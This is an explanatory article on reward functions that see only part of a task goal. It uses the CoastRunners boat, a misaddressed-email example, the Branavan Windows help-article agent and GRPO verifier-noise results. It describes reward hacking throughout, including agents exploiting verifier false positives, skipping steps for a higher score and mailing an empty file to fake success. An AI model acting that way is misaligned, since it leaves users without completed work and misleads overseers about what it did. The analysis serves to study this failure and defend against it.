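# Designing reward functions when the state of the environment shows only part of the task goal

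## How a reward function scores executed actions, and what it cannot see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a video game, a warehouse or a computer desktop. A reward function gives what happened a numerical score, and training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers now use this method to teach language models to browse, write code and operate software, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls agentic reinforcement learning.

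A large part of the method's appeal is that designers don't have to show the agent the right actions. But they do have to write a reward function, which is hard when its inputs leave out what they care about. For example, the reward function for a cleaning robot may receive a camera image that doesn't show the dirt behind the sofa. Designers then score something that usually accompanies success, and the agent learns to do whatever earns a high score.

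### States, actions and trajectories

A state is the situation of the environment at one moment: which windows are open, say, and what each text box contains. An action is one thing the agent does there, such as a click, and it leads to a new state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task:

h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, sₙ)

Here h stands for "history". The notation comes from a 2009 paper by Branavan, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, whose system carried out the instructions in Windows help articles. The agent chooses its actions by a policy, p(a | s; θ), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. θ stands for the agent's adjustable numbers, which in a language model are its weights. The reward function r(h) gives a trajectory h a score. Branavan and colleagues ask only that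 this score correlate with choosing the right actions.

An immediate reward follows each action, while a delayed reward comes only after the last one. Zhang and colleagues allow both in a single function, with one reward for completing the task and smaller ones for progress along the way. Delayed reward alone is harder to learn from, because the agent must infer from a single number at the end which of perhaps fifty clicks deserved the credit.

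Reward functions also differ in how much of the trajectory they depend on. In the textbook setting, each reward depends only on the current state and action, and the trajectory's score is the sum of these rewards. A history-based reward may depend on the whole sequence in any way. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) credits the formal model of such rewards to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996). Checking after the last action whether a folder still exists delays the reward but requires only the final state. Checking that the agent made a backup before deleting the folder requires the history, unless the backup can be found in the final state.

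### How training makes rewarded actions likelier

The goal of training is to find the θ that maximizes expected reward, the average of r(h) over the trajectories the policy produces. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) uses this objective for language-model agents, with a reward of 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. The average reward then equals the success rate, provided that the reward function correctly identifies which tasks were solved.

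No computer can average over every possible trajectory, so policy gradient methods work from samples. The agent makes an attempt, the reward function scores it, and the training program changes θ a little:

θ ← θ + α · r(h) · Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

Here α is a small step size. The gradient term, ∇ log p(aₜ | sₜ; θ), is the direction to move θ to make the action at step t more probable in that state. The formula adds up these directions over the attempt and multiplies the sum by the reward. A positive reward makes every action in the attempt more likely, and a negative reward makes them all less likely. Useless clicks in a good attempt are therefore reinforced along with the useful ones, but this effect tends to cancel out over many attempts because useless clicks also appear in bad ones.

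Many versions subtract a baseline, such as the average score for the same task, so that an attempt becomes more likely only if it scored above the baseline. The environment's workings do not depend on θ, so they do not appear in the formula, and the agent can learn without a model of how the software responds.

The reward function also enters this update only as a multiplier, so the learner receives the score but not the reason for it. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that GRPO, a popular method that compares several attempts at the same task, amplifies whatever the checking program accepts, including mistakes.

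### The goal, the execution state and the agent's own view

The task goal is the result someone wants from the attempt. The execution state is what the environment exposes to the reward function during or after the attempt. This state shows the whole goal in chess, where the final position contains everything that makes it checkmate, but it seldom does in office work. The true reward is the score a trajectory would get if someone could check the goal completely, and the proxy reward is the score it gets from the information available to the reward function.

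*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "partially observed goals" as one source of trouble. According to the paper, most systems of the time assumed that the agent experiences its reward directly, even if it observes the rest of the world imperfectly. But real tasks concern the state of the outside world, and a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes. In principle, some reward function defined only on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. For the cleaning robot, this function would base the reward on the probability that the office is clean, given everything the robot has done and seen, so shutting its eyes would earn nothing. Amodei and colleagues judged such functions prohibitively hard to use in practice because they involve long and complicated dependencies on the past.

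The agent's limited view is a separate problem from the reward function's, and either can occur without the other. In WorkBench, an office simulation studied in *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026), the agent has less information than the grading program. Most of the agent's search tools return at most five results per query, while the grading program compares the final contents of the simulated office with the expected ones. The opposite case, in which the agent has evidence on its screen that the reward function never receives, is worse for training.

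A reward can also be missing altogether. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes this from a partial view of the state, and *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room, after which the agent receives no more rewards even though the task hasn't changed. The agent can at least tell that a reward is missing, whereas a faulty proxy always returns a number and gives no sign when that number is wrong.

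### Why success can be invisible

Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody recorded it. For example, a mail server handles the address of every message, but if the log omits the address, the reward function can't use it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes such hidden information as a feature of the environment that a person can detect but the state description omits. The remedy is to record more, where cost and privacy allow.

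Past events may also leave no trace in the current state. In Key, one of Early and colleagues' test tasks, an agent moves around a plane and must collect a key from one zone before a treasure zone gives any reward. The state contains only the agent's position, so an agent with the key and an agent without it are in identical states when they stand on the same spot in the treasure zone. A reward function can tell them apart if it receives the whole trajectory, which includes any visit to the key zone, but not if it receives only the final state. Early and colleagues trained models with a memory to reconstruct such rewards from trajectories labelled only with an overall score. Agents that learned from these models did as well as agents with direct access to the hidden information, and sometimes better, though the scores came from a program standing in for a human judge. The approach works only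 if the history contains the relevant event. WorkBench's grader has only the final state of a simulated office. As Styles and Miller acknowledge, it cannot grade a task in which the agent only looks something up and answers, because the office is the same afterwards.

The hardest case is a goal in a person's mind. "Send this to whoever needs it" may mean the new project lead, whose name need not appear in any file. Early and colleagues include this case as hidden state in the person who judges, such as a preference about the order of events or a mood shaped by earlier events. More logging does not help here, so somebody has to ask the person, which takes a lot of time. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the ideal measure of a cleaned office would be how happy the user would be after inspecting it for a few hours. Training has to use a quicker measure, such as whether the user seems happy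 on walking in.

### An email log without recipients

In a hypothetical case, a manager tells an agent to email the quarterly report to Dana Ruiz in finance. The company has another Dana, in sales, and the mail program's address box suggests her first. After each attempt, the reward function reads the mail program's log, which lists the name of every attachment and the word "sent", but no recipient. The proxy reward is 1 if the log shows the report as sent and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 if Dana Ruiz gets the report by email.

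| Behaviour | Log | Proxy reward | True reward | Frequency before training | Frequency after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the report to Dana Ruiz | "sent" | 1 | 1 | 20% | 14% |
| Accepts the first suggestion and emails the other Dana | "sent" | 1 | 0 | 40% | 81% |
| Leaves the report in a draft | nothing | 0 | 0 | 30% | 3% |
| Emails Dana Ruiz through a web page that the log does not cover | nothing | 0 | 1 | 10% | 2% |

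Messages to the right Dana and the wrong one produce the same log entry and the same reward. The abandoned draft and the email sent through the web page also receive the same reward, so training cannot favour the correct behaviour in either pair. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a group of different behaviours that receive the same score an equivalence class.

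The frequencies come from a small calculation. The policy has one adjustable number per behaviour, and a softmax converts these numbers into probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward until that reward, which starts at 0.60, reaches 0.95. Over the same period, the true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.16.

Whether a proxy teaches the task depends partly on what the agent already tends to do. The two Danas earned equal scores, but the wrong one was more likely to be chosen at the start, and its lead grew. Under this kind of policy, each behaviour's number changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average. The initial rate is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for the wrong Dana and 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 for the right one. If the address box had suggested Dana Ruiz first, swapping the 40% and the 20%, the same reward function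 would have *raised* the true reward, from 0.50 to 0.83.

Watching the training run more closely would not expose the error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The complete training record, including every attempt, score and gradient, has the same statistical distribution whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor that uses only the record can detect the wrong ones. The paper's remedy is to bring in outside information by auditing particular accepted answers to establish whether they were correct. In the email case, an audit could be a phone call to Dana Ruiz.

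Styles and Miller report that in WorkBench, a simulated office, GPT-4 took harmful actions such as emailing the wrong person on 26% of tasks in 2024, while Claude Fable 5 did so on 1.9% in June 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable because they corrected the benchmark in between. Some of the early errors occurred because models copied a placeholder address from the email tool's documentation. Styles and Miller could count the misdirected emails because their grader had access to the recipients.

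### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A verifier is whatever decides whether a trajectory succeeded and so supplies the reward: a program, a model or a person. When it accepts a failed attempt, as with the email to the wrong Dana, that is a false positive. When it rejects a successful one, as with the email through the web page, that is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi define the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

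false positive rate = P(proxy reward = 1 | true reward = 0)

false negative rate = P(proxy reward = 0 | true reward = 1)

Before training, 70% of the email agent's attempts fail, and the log check accepts 57% of those failures (its false positive rate). It rejects a third of the successful attempts (its false negative rate). After training, the false positive rate is 96% and the false negative rate is 13%. The log check has not changed, but the agent, which used to fail by leaving drafts, now fails by misaddressing the report, and the check cannot detect misaddressed mail. An error rate measured before training can therefore be a poor guide to the rate during training.

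False negatives often have mundane causes. In the original WorkBench, 56 tasks asked for a chart running from a given date onwards. An agent that plotted up to the current day drew the same chart from the same data as the answer key, but failed because the saved file's name contained the wrong end date.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while the serious damage comes from false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. The case of the second Dana is one of these, because the agent triggers it every time it accepts the first suggestion.

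Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that does not achieve the task, or defeats it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The email agent fits this definition even though it has no plan to deceive anyone. A more inventive agent might email itself an empty file with the report's name. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose use of bleach may track how much it cleans, until the designer rewards it for using bleach and it pours the bleach down the drain.

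### The boat race of 2016

The best-known early example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent that had learned to play it. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

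The reward function could have used information from the game to check whether the boat had crossed the finish line, whereas it could not have checked a recipient that was never logged. The designers used the score because it was available and seemed close enough to the goal. Since the game could supply the missing information, the fault was comparatively easy to repair. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have been enough.

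Nine years later, Clark (2025), one of the post's two writers, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the boat is no different from a language model trained on a confusing reward that merely correlates with being helpful. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) partly tested this comparison in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* by giving language models a small grid version of the race without explaining the aim. They compared the reward the models could observe with a hidden measure of progress around the circuit. GPT-5-mini looped between two cells, repeatedly stepping on and off a rewarded tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

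GPT-5-mini's looping on the grid looks more like poor play than a way to gain reward, so it resembles the 2016 case less than it seems to. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 in observed reward, while the model that did the laps averaged 24.07. In the 2016 case, the boat in the lagoon outscored the people who raced. Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are better evidence for Clark's comparison. When they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward across several such grids, that reward rose, hidden performance did not improve, and the gap between the two widened.

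## Windows help articles: rewarding an agent when the fix cannot be checked

Microsoft's support website publishes step-by-step articles on how to install a patch, change a security setting or delete a leftover folder in Windows. In 2009, Branavan and colleagues trained a program to carry out such articles on a computer running Windows 2000. The usual approach was to have people write out the correct clicks for each article and train a program to imitate them. Branavan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to avoid that labour. But a help article is meant to fix something inside the computer, and their reward function could use only the article's text and the objects on the screen.

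### From sentences to clicks

The program works through an article one sentence at a time. Each action consists of a command (left-click, right-click, double-click or type), the on-screen object it applies to, and the words in the sentence it accounts for. Words that call for no action are assigned to a null command. Branavan's doctoral thesis, *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications* (2012), gives the example "click Run, and press OK after typing secpol.msc in the open box". The program has to click Run, type secpol.msc into the box labelled Open and then click OK, although the sentence mentions OK before the typing.

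The state contains the visible objects, with properties such as their labels and positions, as well as the article, the number of the current sentence, and the words of that sentence that earlier actions have used. At each step the program has about 27 possible actions on average, and an article takes about ten actions, which makes roughly 200 trillion possible sequences. An untrained program rewarded only for completing the whole article would almost never receive a reward.

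### The policy and its update

The policy is log-linear. It describes every possible action by a list of numbers called features, φ(s, a), and multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight. The sum of these products is the action's score, and the policy turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a | s; θ) = exp(θ · φ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(θ · φ(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions available in that state. Of the 4,438 features, one measures how closely a word in the sentence resembles an object's label. Others record whether the object is in the foreground, whether it appeared after the last action, or whether a particular word occurs with a particular command. During training the program samples actions from these probabilities, and during testing it takes the most probable one.

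For a log-linear policy, the gradient term in the policy gradient update has a simple form:

∇ log p(a | s; θ) = φ(s, a) − Σₐ′ p(a′ | s; θ) φ(s, a′)

This is the chosen action's features minus the average features of the available actions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the program clicks an object whose label closely resembles a word in the sentence, and the attempt earns a positive reward. The chosen action has more label similarity than the average alternative, so the weight on label similarity goes up.

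Attempts were slow to collect. Resetting Windows took about 30 seconds before each article, and each command took about one second, according to the project page for a follow-up paper, *Reading Between the Lines* by Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay. Branavan and colleagues therefore reused each attempt. They treated the steps from each later point to the end as another training example with its own reward, and they also trained on versions of the attempt that linked the same clicks to different words.

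### Why the reward function did not check the fix

The 2009 paper opens with an article about deleting a temporary folder and notes that one can check whether the folder is gone. But when Branavan and colleagues designed the reward function, they wrote that "verifying task completion is a challenging system issue in its own right" and based the reward on something else.

They did not explain the difficulty, but their set-up suggests where it lay. Every article has a different goal, so a check for a deleted folder is useless for an article about a security setting. Someone would have had to write a separate check for each article, as developers of today's computer-use agents often do, which would have brought back much of the labour that the method was meant to save. The program that reported the computer's state was also limited to objects from the standard Windows 2000 interface library,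 so it missed other objects even when they were on the screen. In his thesis, Branavan acknowledges that the assumption of a fully observable state may fail for tasks that change the system's internal state, and he leaves such tasks to future work.

### The dead-end reward

The substitute is based on how a reader notices a mistake. If the article says to click Services and nothing on the screen is called Services, an earlier step probably went wrong. When the program reaches a sentence, the reward function compares the sentence's words with the labels on the screen at that point. A word matches a label if few enough single-letter changes would turn one into the other. If any sentence has no matching word, the attempt gets −1. Otherwise its score is positive and rises with the share of words that the program linked to real commands and falls with the number of actions.

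The 2009 paper gives no coefficients, but Branavan's thesis has a formula for what each sentence adds when the sentence after it has a match:

(words used / words in the sentence) × (1 − actions / words in the sentence)

The following scores are illustrative. They apply this formula to a made-up article, and they use the 2009 rule of −1 for a dead end. The article is for people who want their browser to display a website's full error messages:

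1. In Internet Explorer, click Tools, and then click Internet Options.
2. Click Advanced, and then clear Show Friendly HTTP Error Messages.
3. Click OK.

In every attempt that gets past sentence 1, the program makes the two correct clicks and links five of its ten words to them, which adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. These attempts differ in sentence 2, which also has ten words.

| Attempt | Behaviour | Words used in sentence 2 | Actions in sentence 2 | Proxy reward | True reward |
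|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Opens the Advanced tab and clears the right box | 8 | 2 | 0.40 + 0.64 = 1.04 | 1 |
| Wrong but matching | Opens the tab and clears "Show friendly URLs" | 8 | 2 | 0.40 + 0.64 = 1.04 | 0 |
| Skipped | Opens the tab, links the whole sentence to that click and moves on | 10 | 1 | 0.40 + 0.90 = 1.30 | 0 |
| Dead end | Closes the browser during sentence 1, so nothing matches sentence 2 | none | none | −1 | 0 |

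The reward function distinguishes the dead end from the other attempts, but it gives clearing the wrong box the same score as clearing the right one. Skipping the box earns more than clearing it, because the program takes one fewer action and the OK button is on the screen either way. Even a correct attempt that used all ten words would earn only 1.20.

The dead-end reward is a good check on clicks that open something, because the next sentence usually names an object inside the new window. But a program can usually follow the next sentence without having changed a setting, so the reward is a poor check on those clicks, even though changing the setting is often the actual fix. No sentence follows the last one, so a program that clicked Cancel instead of OK, discarding the new setting, would lose no reward.

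Branavan and colleagues also acknowledged that their reward does not penalize every incorrect attempt, because a sentence may match the screen by accident. An article reproduced in the thesis ends by telling the reader to set a service to start automatically. The Windows taskbar normally displays a button labelled Start, so this sentence would match almost wherever the program had ended up. The reward also gives −1 to a perfect attempt if the article includes a remark that names nothing on the screen, such as a warning that the next step takes several minutes.

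### How many articles the program carried out

The data consisted of 128 articles, with 70 for training, 18 for development and 40 for testing. Their wording varied a good deal, with at least six ways of telling the reader to click Internet Options on the Tools menu.

Branavan and colleagues measured success separately from the reward, by comparing the program's actions with a correct sequence that people had written out for each test article. An article counted as correct only if every command and every object matched. A program that had learned to collect rewards from false matches would therefore have done badly on the test. The measure still does not check whether the fix worked, and an unusual but effective route would count as a failure.

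The comparison systems used the same policy and features. With full annotation, the reward was 1 if an attempt matched the human sequence and 0 otherwise. With partial annotation, 20 of the 70 training articles had human sequences and the other 50 used the dead-end reward. The best simple baseline left-clicked whichever object the sentence named first.

| Training signal | Correct actions | Correct articles |
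|---|---|---|
| Best simple baseline | 0.287 | 0.100 |
| Dead-end reward only | 0.647 | 0.375 |
| 20 of 70 articles annotated | 0.723 | 0.475 |
| All 70 articles annotated | 0.756 | 0.525 |

The program trained on the dead-end reward carried out 15 of the 40 test articles correctly, compared with 4 for the baseline and 21 for the program with full annotation. With so few articles, the difference between 15 and 21 is not statistically significant in the thesis, but the difference between those two programs in single actions carried out correctly is.

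This is a strong result, given that clearing the right check box never earned the agent more than clearing its neighbour. A likely reason is that all the articles share the same weights, whereas each behaviour in the example of the two Danas had its own adjustable number. In the Windows system, clicking an object whose label doesn't fit the sentence often leads to a dead end, which should raise the weight on label similarity. That same weight then favours the right check box. Branavan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

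They also measured how often the program linked words to the right action in the articles it carried out correctly. It did so for 82% of the words with the dead-end reward and 99% with full annotation. Stretching word spans, as in the skipped attempt above, would lower the share of correctly linked words, but so would ordinary mistakes. The paper does not report how often an attempt with a positive reward was wrong.

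### Crossblock, where the reward function can check the goal

The same paper includes a task with no hidden goal. Crossblock is an online puzzle in which the player clears a grid of squares by drawing straight lines through them. Each line must cross an exact number of squares, between two and seven depending on the puzzle. Players found the game hard enough that they posted written tutorials for it. Branavan and colleagues used 50 of these, 40 for training and 10 for testing, and averaged the results over five such splits.

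All 50 puzzles have the same goal, an empty grid, so one rule can check them all. An attempt gets −1 if it ends in a position from which the player can no longer clear the grid. A solved puzzle gets a positive reward proportional to the share of the tutorial's words that the program used. In their conference slides, Branavan and colleagues describe the puzzle reward as "Check if we won the puzzle" and the Windows reward as "Check if we hit a dead-end".

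With this reward, the program solved 45.3% of the test puzzles, compared with 63.0% with full annotation and 52.3% when 10 of the 40 training tutorials were annotated. A version without access to the words of the tutorial solved 34%, so the text helped, but the program could often win without it. Those wins are successes if the aim is to solve puzzles, but false positives if the aim is to teach a program to follow instructions, since the grid looks the same whether or not the program followed the tutorial. The Windows articles leave less room for such false positives, because only the text defines what the program should do.

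### Was visibility the bottleneck?

The hidden goal was probably not the main obstacle in Windows, because the reward used in the Crossblock puzzle fell about as far short of full annotation. The dead-end reward in Windows achieved 71% of the article accuracy that full annotation achieved (0.375 out of 0.525), and the completion reward in Crossblock achieved 72% (0.453 out of 0.630).

The near-tie is only suggestive, since the two tasks differ in their language, their features and the number of choices per step. A proper test would train on the same Windows articles twice, once with the dead-end reward and once with a real check of each fix, which Branavan and colleagues did not have. However, the failures within Windows support the same conclusion. The program trained on the dead-end reward failed on 25 of the 40 test articles, and the program that had a human sequence for every training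 article failed on 19. Most of the failures thus had some cause other than the reward, such as too few training articles or a policy that could not plan ahead. One wrong click could also ruin all the later steps.

A complete sequence of correct actions also shows the learner what to do at every step, whereas with even a perfect completion check, the learner must find a successful sequence by itself. The gap in Crossblock probably reflects this difference.

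None of this makes the dead-end reward safe for a more capable learner. The 2009 program had a simple policy and 70 training articles, and a program with better search might well discover that skipping check boxes increases its reward.

### The 2010 response: a better learner with a similar reward

The follow-up paper improved the learner but still did not check whether the goal had been reached. Branavan and colleagues wanted to handle instructions such as "open control panel", which stand for several clicks that the article doesn't mention. In Windows 2000, this meant clicking Start, then Settings, then Control Panel. The 2009 policy could not learn this because it chose commands using only the current screen and was designed for text that described every command.

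The new program kept a record of what each command had done on each screen during training. When choosing an action, it could look up the screens that action had led to. New features described the highest reward reachable through those screens, the number of steps needed to get it, and the average reward that earlier attempts had earned there. If clicking Start and then Settings had once brought up the Control Panel icon, the program could use that record when an article mentioned the control panel.

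The reward function became even simpler. An attempt received a positive reward if every sentence had at least one command whose words matched the label of the object it acted on, and a negative reward otherwise. In the browser example, this rule would penalize the click on Cancel but not the wrong check box or the skipped one, because the click on Advanced satisfies the rule for the whole sentence. Branavan and colleagues found that this reward performed about as well as the 2009 one.

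The share of the original test articles carried out correctly rose from 0.375 to 0.517, almost the level the 2009 program had reached with full annotation. This is the best evidence that something other than the hidden goal limited the earlier program, since the new reward function had no more information about the fix than the old one. Annotation still raised the new program's score, to 0.650.

Another test used 60 new articles containing high-level instructions, each of which required about three commands on average. The 2009 program carried out none of these articles correctly. The new program carried out 61.5% of the high-level instructions and 28.3% of the articles correctly. The high-level instructions often came near the beginning of an article, where a mistake spoiled all the steps after it.

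Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the record. When Branavan and colleagues replaced it with one of the same size built from random commands, accuracy on high-level instructions fell from 62% to 28%. Training on human sequences also lowered accuracy on these instructions, to 49%, although it slightly raised the share of whole articles carried out correctly. Their explanation for this drop is that a program trained on correct sequences explores less and so learns less about where other clicks lead.

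### The 2017 response: giving the reward function the simulator's state

In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) gave the missing information to the reward function during training. Their agent moved blocks around a simulated board according to written instructions, such as placing the block with the Toyota logo just to the right of the one with the SRI logo. The agent received only the instruction, camera images of the board and its own previous action, while the reward function received the exact position of every block from the simulator. Robotics researchers had already used this arrangement, called an instrumented training environment. The agent needs no reward after training, so it can then work without the block positions.

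The reward for an action a in state s was:

- 1 if the agent stopped with the blocks in the goal position
- −1 if it stopped anywhere else
- −1 if the action failed, for example because another block was in the way
- −δ, a small penalty, for any other action

The agent could rarely hit the goal position exactly, so Misra and colleagues counted the position as correct if the blocks' distances from their goals added up to less than the width of one block.

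The reward function for the blocks task required the blocks' goal positions as well as access to the state. These positions came from an existing dataset that paired each instruction with a starting position and a goal position, and included 11,871 instructions for training. In Windows, a reward function with access to every file and setting would still have needed someone to specify, for each article, which of them should change.

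The reward was also too rare to learn from. The agent had 81 possible actions at each step and needed about 15 steps to complete a task, so random exploration almost never reached the goal. Misra and colleagues therefore added shaping terms, which are extra rewards for signs of progress. One of them paid for the change in distance to the goal:

F = φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ(s) = −η · (distance from s to the goal)

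Here φ is a measure of progress rather than a list of features, s′ is the state after the action, and η is a scaling constant. An agent that moves a block closer and then back again gains nothing overall, so it cannot collect reward by going in circles the way the boat in CoastRunners did. A theorem guarantees that such terms do not change which policy is best, but only if training maximizes the total reward. Misra and colleagues instead maximized the immediate reward of each action, which needs fewer examples, and relied on experiments to show that the terms still helped. Their other shaping term rewarded the agent for copying a demonstration when it was in a similar position.

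On the test instructions, reinforcement learning reduced the blocks' average distance from their goals to 3.78 block widths, 24% less than the 4.95 for a program trained only to imitate demonstrations. Leaving every block in place gave 6.23. The form of the reward mattered as much as its access to the state. When Misra and colleagues used only the negative distance to the goal as the reward, which was just as visible, the average distance on the development instructions was 8.36, compared with 5.95 for an agent that did nothing.

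Many of the remaining errors came from the agent's limited view. It often got close to the goal but failed to stop. On the development instructions it took an average of 28.7 steps, compared with 15.2 in the demonstrations, and it reached the 40-step limit in 55% of attempts. The reward function detected exactly when the block had arrived, but the agent had to recognize this from camera images, and it had seldom reached the goal during training.

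Knowing the position of every block was not enough to check every instruction. Misra and colleagues sampled 100 instructions and found that 92 described only where the block should end up. The other eight prescribed a route, such as moving a block two steps north first, and a reward based on the final position does not depend on whether the agent followed that route.

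## When a reward that only correlates with success is good enough

Branavan and colleagues gave up on checking whether a Windows fix had worked and used a substitute reward. They defended this with the general argument that, when nobody has written out the right actions, "this feedback only needs to correlate with action sequence quality". Earlier in the paper they made a stronger claim, that because the reward correlates with correctness, "the θ that maximizes expected reward will yield the best actions".

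The made-up browser article in the previous section shows that the stronger claim is false. If its four attempts are equally common, the dead-end reward and the true reward have a positive correlation of about 0.28, mainly because closing the browser scores so badly. Yet the attempt that skips the check box scores highest. A correlation describes the program's current behaviour, whereas training pushes the program towards whatever scores highest. The weaker claim holds up better, though how well depends on the kind of mistakes the reward function makes.

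### Youden's index as a gap in expected reward

Suppose a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 and its errors are random. Whether it errs may then depend on whether the attempt was right, but otherwise only on chance. A right attempt earns 1 minus the false negative rate on average, and a wrong attempt earns the false positive rate. The gap between these two averages is Youden's index, a statistic from 1950:

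J = (share of right attempts accepted) − (share of wrong attempts accepted) = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often. It is negative for a verifier that accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones.

Let J be the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. If a share s of the attempts is right, the average reward, which serves as the baseline in training, is the false positive rate plus sJ. On average, a right attempt scores (1 − s)J above this baseline and a wrong one scores sJ below it. With a perfect verifier, these margins would be 1 − s and s. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. For example, a verifier that accepts 80% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, which halves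 the signal.

This makes the 2009 claim precise. For rewards of 0 and 1, the covariance between the proxy reward and the true reward is s(1 − s)J, so the proxy correlates positively with success exactly when J is above zero.

### Learning above zero, collapse below it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where training leads with such a verifier. They divided a language model's answers to a question into right and wrong ones and followed the share of wrong answers, p, under an idealized version of GRPO. In the simplest case, p changes at this rate:

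rate of change of p = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is a step size and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which GRPO divides by. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed, so random errors change how fast the model learns but not the outcome.

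The result rests on several assumptions:

- Errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, and J keeps the same sign throughout training.
- The training steps are small, and sampling luck averages out.
- The model already gives a right answer some of the time, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never occurs.
- Training includes no KL penalty, which is a common penalty for straying from the original model. With one, training settles on a mixture of right and wrong answers, and J influences the proportions.

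To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped unit test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
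| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The experiments supported the prediction about the sign of J. The evidence about final outcomes is weaker because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind. Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have ended.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 also show that false positives can do more harm than false negatives at the same J. This may be because false positives lower J/σ more in the formula. At a success rate of 12.8%, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for one that rejects 70% of right answers, so the first verifier's J/σ is less than half as large. This calculation is rough because success rates vary from problem to problem.

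### How a systematic error gets past Youden's index

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on the question or the answer, and not just on whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain word makes systematic errors. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid such errors.

Errors caused by hidden state are usually systematic rather than random. If a mail log omits recipients, a reward based on that log accepts every email sent to the wrong Dana. In that example, J was about 0.10 before training and −0.09 afterwards.

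A verifier with a much better J can fail in the same way. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose that each behaviour's share of the attempts, x, grows in proportion to how far its acceptance rate, a, exceeds the average:

rate of change of x = x · (a − average acceptance rate)

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to model natural selection. Rad and colleagues derive closely related equations for GRPO. At the start, 20% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of these. Another 79% are ordinary failures, and the verifier accepts 10% of them. The remaining 1% use an exploit that the verifier always accepts.

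| Time | Correct | Ordinary failures | Exploit | Average proxy reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 79% | 1% | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 7.2 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The verifier starts with a false positive rate of only 11% and a J of 0.79, which is higher than in any of the noisy Python runs. Training works well at first. But as the ordinary failures disappear, the exploit makes up more of the remaining failures, and the false positive rate rises. The proxy reward rises throughout, but the true success rate starts falling at about t = 7, when J reaches zero. At about t = 30, the exploit becomes more common than correct behaviour.

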